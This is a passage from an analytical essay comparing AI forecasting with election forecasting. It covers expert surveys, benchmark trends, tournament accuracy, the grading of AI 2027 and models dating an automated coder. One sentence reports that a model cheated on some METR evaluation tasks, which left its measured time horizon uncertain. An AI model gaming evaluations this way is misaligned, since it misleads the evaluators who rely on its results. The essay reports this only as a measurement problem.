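Pollsters can estimate house effects by comparing firms that poll the same race, and the election result then shows how far off the average firm was. Randomly assigning respondents to question wordings allows the same comparison, but no outcome so far shows which wording was closer to the truth. Adamczewski pools the questions about tasks and occupations and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which wording to prefer,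 although Adamczewski is only moderately confident that it improves on separate figures. Adamczewski also finds that, as if newspapers printed only one pollster's results, people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

#### Later surveys

Other surveys have changed the definition as well as the wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires AI to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that answers new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system must outperform a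 professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The experts' median date of 2050 and the superforecasters' of 2047 are close to the 2023 date for all tasks, but they aren't directly comparable with it because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

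Who is surveyed, and when, also matters. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they were probably more interested in rapid AI progress than a typical researcher. By November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. These figures don't show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed, because the questions were different.

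#### House effects in the trend

Measurements of AI capability have their own house effects. METR (2026) explains that its time horizons depend on whom it timed and how it averaged their times. Top engineers would be faster than the professionals it used, and using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. If every time horizon were 25% longer, a trend in which they double every 131 days would reach any given length about six weeks sooner.

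The required success rate makes more difference. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the time horizon at 98% is a hundred times shorter than at 50% and grows at the same rate, it would reach any given length about 2.4 years later than the 50% horizon. As long as exponential growth continues, even large measurement errors translate into fairly short delays. Changing the wording of an expert survey can move the forecast date by much more.

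### No count settles whether AGI has arrived

Even with a general definition of AGI, people can disagree about whether a particular system meets it. LEAP settles this by a vote, counting AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agrees that it exists. Forecasters therefore have to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2040, and that the panel would recognise it 70% of the time if it existed and wrongly announce it 10% of the time if it didn't. The expert should then forecast a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) that the panel will vote that AGI exists. The expert's score will partly reflect their opinion about the panel.

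Prediction platforms write specific tests whose results anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues think this biases the platforms' forecasts toward early dates, because a narrow test is easier to pass than a broad definition is to meet.

Forecasters can still estimate the minimum size of long-range errors before the outcome is known, by looking at revisions. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. Whatever the true date is, at least one of those forecasts was wrong by six and a half years or more. The date for all occupations moved by 48 years, so at least one of those forecasts was wrong by at least 24 years. The actual errors could be much larger, because someone who repeats the same wrong date every year makes no revisions.

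The premise that errors can be measured mostly holds for shorter-term forecasts, because they do resolve. Forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues can be checked every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But only some of those questions were about AI, and the tournament ran in 2022.

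### What would play the part of election day

Election forecasters always know how much time is left before the result. AI forecasters know this only when the question has a fixed date, such as what the longest time horizon will be on 31 December. The comparison is then plausible, with that date serving as election day. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone answering the next day knew that most of the expected increase had already happened. News about AI comes in bursts when laboratories release models, so one release can improve a forecast more than months of waiting.

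A question about when something will happen has no fixed date like election day. The time remaining is what the forecaster is trying to find out, so it can't also determine how much weight to give trends and expert judgment. The expected wait also doesn't shrink steadily as time passes. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the question is asked, although the evidence comes from a small set of old predictions. More recently, forecasts have moved to earlier dates. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven in roughly six years. Most of that drop came from people changing their minds, which doesn't show that the later forecast was more accurate.

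The event being forecast may have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Forecasters can get around the problem by asking for the chance of arrival by several fixed dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. They can then set separate weights for each date as it approaches. But this format affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers who estimated probabilities for given years implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who estimated years for given probabilities. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate and gave them equal weight, which is sensible until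 some of the dates have passed.

### Benchmarks as the polls

The two fields can also be matched by treating benchmark results as the polls, and compute, spending and algorithms as the fundamentals. In some respects this fits better. A benchmark samples tasks as a poll samples voters, and it measures something that exists today. The index that Ho and colleagues developed then resembles a polling average, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty as a poll aggregator estimates each polling firm's lean. Like polls, many benchmarks can err in the same direction at once, for example if test questions leak into training data and inflate scores.

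Compute, spending and algorithms resemble the economy in election forecasts because they help cause the result. In the survey of AI authors, researchers estimated, for each of five inputs, how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of it. They considered all five important, but thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. The inputs have mostly grown together, so it would be hard to separate their effects with a regression. Election forecasters have the same problem with economic series that rise and fall together.

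Under the original comparison, a forecaster would shift weight from trends to experts as the date approached. Under this rival one, the latest benchmark scores gain weight, because they play the role of polls. The rival mapping is clearly better for forecasting the top ECI score next month, because the current score plus about one point, a month's growth at the recent rate, is hard to beat unless someone knows about an unreleased model. Experts become a third source, like the race ratings in some congressional forecasts, and the forecaster has to estimate a separate weight for each of the three.

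Benchmarks work like polls when the forecaster is predicting benchmark scores, because today's scores are early readings of the same quantity, but they may be biased as a guide to useful work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench was designed to track AI research but has clean tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. Two people who expect the same scores can therefore expect AGI at very different dates, depending on how well they think scores reflect useful work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

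Under both mappings, voters' opinions can move in either direction, while the best AI score so far can only stay the same or rise. "The same as today's polls" is therefore a serious forecast in an election. Election fundamentals indicate where opinion will settle, whereas AI fundamentals indicate how fast scores will grow. If benchmark scores point to growth of 14 ECI points a year and inputs point to 10, the two forecasts differ by a third of a point after a month and by 20 points after five years, which is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

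AI capabilities can also affect their own fundamentals. Ho and colleagues note that AI systems could contribute to AI research and speed up algorithmic progress. A candidate's lead in the polls has much less effect on the economy before the vote.

### What carries over

AI forecasters can use past errors to weight trend extrapolation and expert judgment wherever both have forecast the same quantity and the result is known. For now, those are mostly forecasts of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue over a year or two. An election model's weights, such as the 81% that 538 gave polls with 69 days left, aren't suitable for AI forecasts because they were based on the size of polling errors.

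Weights should also depend on how far ahead the forecast is, but a good one-year record doesn't show whether they should shift toward trends or experts as that distance grows. Suppose trends and experts are equally accurate one year ahead and their errors are uncorrelated. The error from a wrong growth rate accumulates in proportion to time. Errors from unrelated yearly surprises partly cancel out, so their combined size grows only with the square root of time. The table shows the best weight on the trend, depending on which source has the growth-rate error.

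| Years ahead | Trend has the wrong growth rate | Experts have the wrong growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |

Both columns fit the same one-year record. Until longer-range forecasts resolve, the choice between them depends on an argument about what is likely to go wrong, and weights near 50% with a wide interval are easier to defend than either extreme.

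The allowance for shared error is the part of election forecasting that applies most directly to AI, where it probably needs to be larger. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is possible when experts rely heavily on the published trend, averaging cuts it by only 5%.

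## How accurate trends and experts have been about AI

Forecasters who want to weight trends and experts by their past errors about AI have little evidence to use. Most of it comes from a 2022 tournament, a survey about 2025, the monthly LEAP panel and the scenario AI 2027.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* feeds some of their answers into a compute model. It reports that the organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

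Four of the questions were about AI test results. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to each actual outcome.

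| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on how fast the same few laboratories improved their models. If they count as a single case, they favour the experts by only 2.8 to 1.

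The experts' lead may also have little to do with knowledge of AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why they beat superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, but not on climate technology, where it was slow.

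Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one group over another.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend algorithm either, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change algorithm. These results are not a strong argument for giving trends most of the weight in AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that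 change slowly. AI benchmark scores do not fit either description. The institute's summary also combines all subjects and gives no separate result for AI, so it can't be used to set a starting weight for AI forecasts. On the benchmark questions, the no-change algorithm must have done badly, because scores rose a great deal. How well a trend line did would depend on which earlier scores it was fitted to.

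Human forecasters had similar results in an earlier series of contests, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. In the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still predicted too little progress. Experts seem to have learned faster from their first underestimates, though two years is a short record.

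The tournament also gives little guidance on how to weight long-range forecasts. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so giving more weight to the people with the best short-run scores would hardly have changed the group's long-run answers.

### Benchmark scores for 2025

Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, and their median benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline, their median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. The other four benchmarks are scored as percentages, so their results need more careful interpretation because scores cannot exceed 100%.

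Moving from 50% to 60% is easier than moving from 89% to 99%, although both are gains of ten points. One way to allow for this is to measure progress in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

On the log-odds scale, a model's steady improvement still appears steady when its percentage score starts to flatten. The last column of the table divides the actual gain in log-odds by the gain the median forecast implied.

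| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

Forecasters missed Cybench by 20 percentage points and SWE-bench Verified by only 7, but the two errors are equally large in log-odds. Progress on Cybench was about twice as fast as they expected, and progress on SWE-bench Verified was about half as fast. Weights based on percentage-point errors would therefore give too much credit to forecasts near the maximum score, where large errors about pace look small.

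Using log-odds doesn't entirely remove the ceiling on scores, because some benchmark questions are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that SWE-bench Verified's error rate is probably 5% to 10%, and the models it has run on the benchmark have together solved only 87% of the problems. A forecast of 88% was therefore close to the highest score anyone could reasonably expect. People who gave reasons for their forecasts argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start climbing. That was a sensible argument, since it is often true, but it was wrong in this case.

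The FrontierMath forecast also looks better than it was, because forecasters got the final figure right only after they had seen most of the rise in scores. The survey opened when the best score was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 then scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the best score had passed the median pre-o3 forecast by the end of 2024, a year early.

The forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Extending the trend would not have corrected this error, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year, much faster than the two- to threefold growth many of them assumed. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

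They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence for either group's long-range dates.

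### The time horizon in 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 survey allows a closer comparison with a trend. The panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, as mentioned earlier, and the median was 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. The survey opened on 20 April, 8.4 months before the end of the year, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. An exponential trend gives

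1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ doubling time in months)

The result is 3.4 hours if horizons double every seven months, METR's original estimate, and 6.4 hours if they double every four months, as they had more recently.

The experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 is exactly what the older trend predicts, but they could have used quite different methods or just expected the record to roughly double. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that would happen in September 2027. The median expert said 2030. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030, horizons would have to double only once every 29 to 39 months. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown right after 2026 or many of them weren't extending a trend at all. Superforecasters, who said 2028, were closer to the trend.

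METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The record can't fall, so the experts' median will be right only if the best model's horizon at the end of December is less than half an hour longer, which is very unlikely. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, the recent rate in Faisal's account, it will be about 14 hours at the end of the year, four times the experts' median.

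*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a large share of spending on compute. That was a reasonable judgment, but by November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown. Cotra's trend-based forecast for the end of 2026 had already begun to look too low in March.

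Long horizons are hard to measure, however, so the latest figures are imprecise. The test that METR used until November had 228 tasks, and only five took people 16 hours or longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. That gap is larger than most of the disagreements between forecasters that the measurement is supposed to settle.

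### Todd's scorecard

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and later published how those forecasts and other people's had turned out by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
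| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in spring |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, annualised, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel but still underestimated the pace of progress on the first two questions. Todd's median revenue forecast, $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of 2026, may not prove too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

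Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, but the faster trend continued and the average was too low. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who adds the same number of points each year will underestimate later scores.

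LEAP's experts made similar errors on programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was only five of the test's 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Solving two more is real progress, though it sounds much less dramatic than reaching a 2030 forecast four years early.

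### Mathematics

Forecasters' largest misses have been in mathematics. When LEAP began in 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% expected 90% or more. AI passed 90% in 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

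A median date shows only when people thought the chance would reach 50%, so a miss of 28 years is not necessarily as much worse than the others as it sounds. The score depends on the probability the researchers gave to a solution by September 2026. If we assume, for simplicity, that they expected the same chance every year, a median of 2054 implies a probability of about 4%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* allows the same calculation for LEAP. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That implies a median date of about 2037, 17 years earlier than the median in the forecast above, but only about a 6% chance by September 2026. The two forecasts therefore gave almost the same probability to what happened. Todd's estimate of 7% by the end of 2027 was no better, even though Todd expected faster progress than most of the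 panel.

The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of LEAP's panel gave a chance above 81% by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Across all the questions that allowed a range, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median alone shows neither. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy gave similar forecasts, so choosing a particular profession would not have helped much.

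Forecasts of this kind differ partly because they define success differently. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof, so a forecaster who expected a solution in 2026 could still have given a later date.

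It is hard to see which trend would have predicted the result. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but the benchmark's problems have known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, so even a perfect forecast of the scores might not have led to a correct forecast of the discovery.

### Optimists who expected too much

The most detailed optimistic forecast is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence, with figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those figures with what happened and calculated a pace for each, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

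In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, while its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published chart, which contained an error.

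The overall figure depends on how they combine the separate ones. They got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, which they preferred. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Later data raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At that rate, an event the scenario predicted for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

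This is a good record for a scenario that many people considered extreme, but the forecasters graded their own work, and some of the grades rest on judgment. For example, they found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. AI 2027 also described the single course of events its writers considered most likely, which came earlier than their median dates, so the accuracy of its pace does not measure the accuracy of their full forecasts.

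Others expected a jump in 2025 that did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, Ryan Greenblatt says he had thought it plausible that models would reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days that year compared with 185 days in 2024, but in this case the trend was still a better guide than the argument for a jump.

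AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026. Four were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders or experts are in general. Todd's broader impression is that events company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

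A trend can also predict benchmark results accurately but greatly overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the best models on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, while the internal data suggested about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models narrowed the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

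The size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks people give a model are impossible, the model must complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, so the two horizons would differ even if the model's ability were the same. This could explain a large part of the gap, but METR's own update also supports Naam's view. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful.

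### Which forecasts get a score

Most of the recent misses underestimated progress, but early results exaggerate this pattern because they reveal forecast dates that were too late sooner than those that were too early. The forecast of 2054 for a mathematical breakthrough has already proved too late, because the breakthrough had happened by 2026. If a forecast of 2040 for some other achievement is 30 years too early, nobody will know until 2040.

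Forecasts for a fixed date avoid this problem, since they resolve whatever happens. Their record is more mixed. Forecasts were too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Even these questions are not a random sample of what AI might do, because organisers choose benchmarks that people are working on, and laboratories train their models to do well on popular ones. Progress on tasks that nobody measures may be much slower.

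Very few of these exercises recorded a trend forecast alongside the human one, and without both it is hard to decide how much weight each should get. Someone who fits the trend afterwards can choose between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time knowing which did better. For the 2026 time horizon, that choice changes the forecast by 3 hours. The experts' median was practically identical to the older trend, so changing the weight between those two would have made almost no difference.

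The revenue forecasts for 2025 show the same difficulty, and in this case the result is known. A forecaster who tripled the correct starting figure would have expected $19.2 billion, and the survey's median was $16 billion. Any weighted average of the two would have been at least $11 billion too low. Survey organisers could build a more useful record by fixing a trend rule before each survey opens, publishing its forecast on the same day, and scoring both the trend forecast and the survey when the question resolves.

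## How AI forecasters combine models and judgment

Forecasters rarely use past errors to calculate how much weight to give models and judgment, because so few AI forecasts have resolved. They combine the two more loosely, and the weights are often a by-product of the procedure. Some put experts' estimates into a model, and others average several models using weights they choose themselves. Many also adjust a model's answer by hand before publishing it. Epoch AI pooled published model-based and judgment-based forecasts.

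### Tournament forecasts in a compute model

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in 2023, estimates the chance that developers train transformative AI in each future year. It resembles Cotra's biological anchors model but uses a different threshold. The calculation for any year has three steps:

1. Multiply spending on the largest training run by the number of operations a dollar buys. This gives the training compute available.
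2. Multiply that by the gains from better algorithms. This gives effective compute.
3. Find the probability that transformative AI needs no more effective compute than that.

The probabilities in step 3 come from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. The default settings extend historical trends and give a median arrival date of 2036.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced the model's defaults for spending and algorithms with forecasts from the 2022 tournament, but kept Epoch AI's settings for hardware and the compute requirement. About a third of the tournament's experts worked in fields other than AI or catastrophic risk.

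| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6–4.5x | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x |
| Median arrival date in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 in the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
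| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth affected the results most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Together, these two factors would raise effective compute 1.8-fold a year at the top of the superforecasters' ranges, 2.0-fold at the top of the experts' ranges, and 2.2-fold at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges.

The tournament's spending forecasts now look far too low. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2020. If spending had grown by 11% a year, the hardware cost per operation would have had to fall by a factor of about 4.5 every year to produce that growth. Some participants had argued in 2022 that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

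The forecasts for algorithms have a different problem, which is that the tournament question was about how efficiently developers could train an image classifier, while the model needs a rate for AI in general. Efficiency on that measure had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, which is the top of the experts' range. Many participants extended that trend. Others gave low figures because hardly anyone was submitting new results to the leaderboard that tracked it. The lack of submissions is a good reason to expect slow progress on the leaderboard, but it is weak evidence about language models.

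#### Why the direct answers were so much lower

Given superforecasters' own inputs, the model produces a chance of transformative AI by 2070 that is 14 times the one they gave when asked directly. The two figures describe slightly different events. The survey defined transformative AI as causing world output in one year to exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The model estimates when developers will train a sufficiently capable system, and the economy might take years to respond. But even a twenty-year delay would explain only a small part of the gap, because the model gives a 38% chance by 2050 with those inputs.

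The model may also omit obstacles that the forecasters considered important. They supplied figures for spending and algorithms but never endorsed the compute requirement. Some may have thought that no amount of compute would be enough with present methods, or that regulation or slow construction would prevent such rapid growth. If transformative AI requires both the model's compute and the absence of such obstacles, the superforecasters' answers imply a 7% chance (3.75 ÷ 53) that no such obstacle prevents it by 2070, and the experts' answers imply 25%. Someone can believe either figure without contradiction, and Epoch AI did not present the default results as its staff's overall view.

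There is also some evidence of incoherence. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later took the survey gave a median chance of 2.75% that such growth would happen by 2100. In the survey, their median was 3.75% by 2070. An event can't be more likely by an earlier date than by a later one, so unless they had changed their minds, one of those answers was wrong. But this gap is only one percentage point, compared with 49 between the model and the direct answers.

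Most of the gap probably comes from doubts about whether enough compute would lead to 15% growth. Averaging the two figures would give 28%, which reflects neither the forecasters' view nor the model's assumptions. It would be more useful to ask the forecasters how likely transformative AI would be if developers had enough compute, and multiply that by the model's probability that they will have it.

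### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project also uses judgment for a model's inputs, but then has to combine several versions of the model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their AI Futures Model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth as AI takes over more of the research. To get a date, they also need to know how much effective compute an automated coder requires, which they can estimate in three ways.

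One method is to extrapolate METR's time horizons to the horizon that an automated coder would have. Nobody knows what that horizon is, so forecasters have to use their judgment to choose it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years of human work to one, at 80% success, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. In a simple extrapolation where the horizon doubles every four months, that change makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

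A larger problem is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Another way is to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The forecasters estimate the present uplift and how fast it is growing. They use these estimates to calculate how the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, and therefore how much effective compute AI would need to do them all. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

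The remaining method extrapolates the leading developer's revenue. That company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the ECI is now rising by 15 points a year. It expects revenue growth to slow soon, so it assumes that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it builds an automated coder. At sixfold growth a year, raising that guess tenfold would make the forecast date about 1.3 years later.

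Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post trusted revenue the least of the three. A lab can sell more AI without getting much closer to replacing its programmers, and competition could hold revenue down while capabilities improve.

### The uplift example, step by step

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1x means AI doesn't speed engineers up at all, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain from AI.

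The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. The number of doublings is

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

That takes about 21 months at five months each, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x now, 20x needed, doubling every 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
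| 32x needed | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x now | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x now | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
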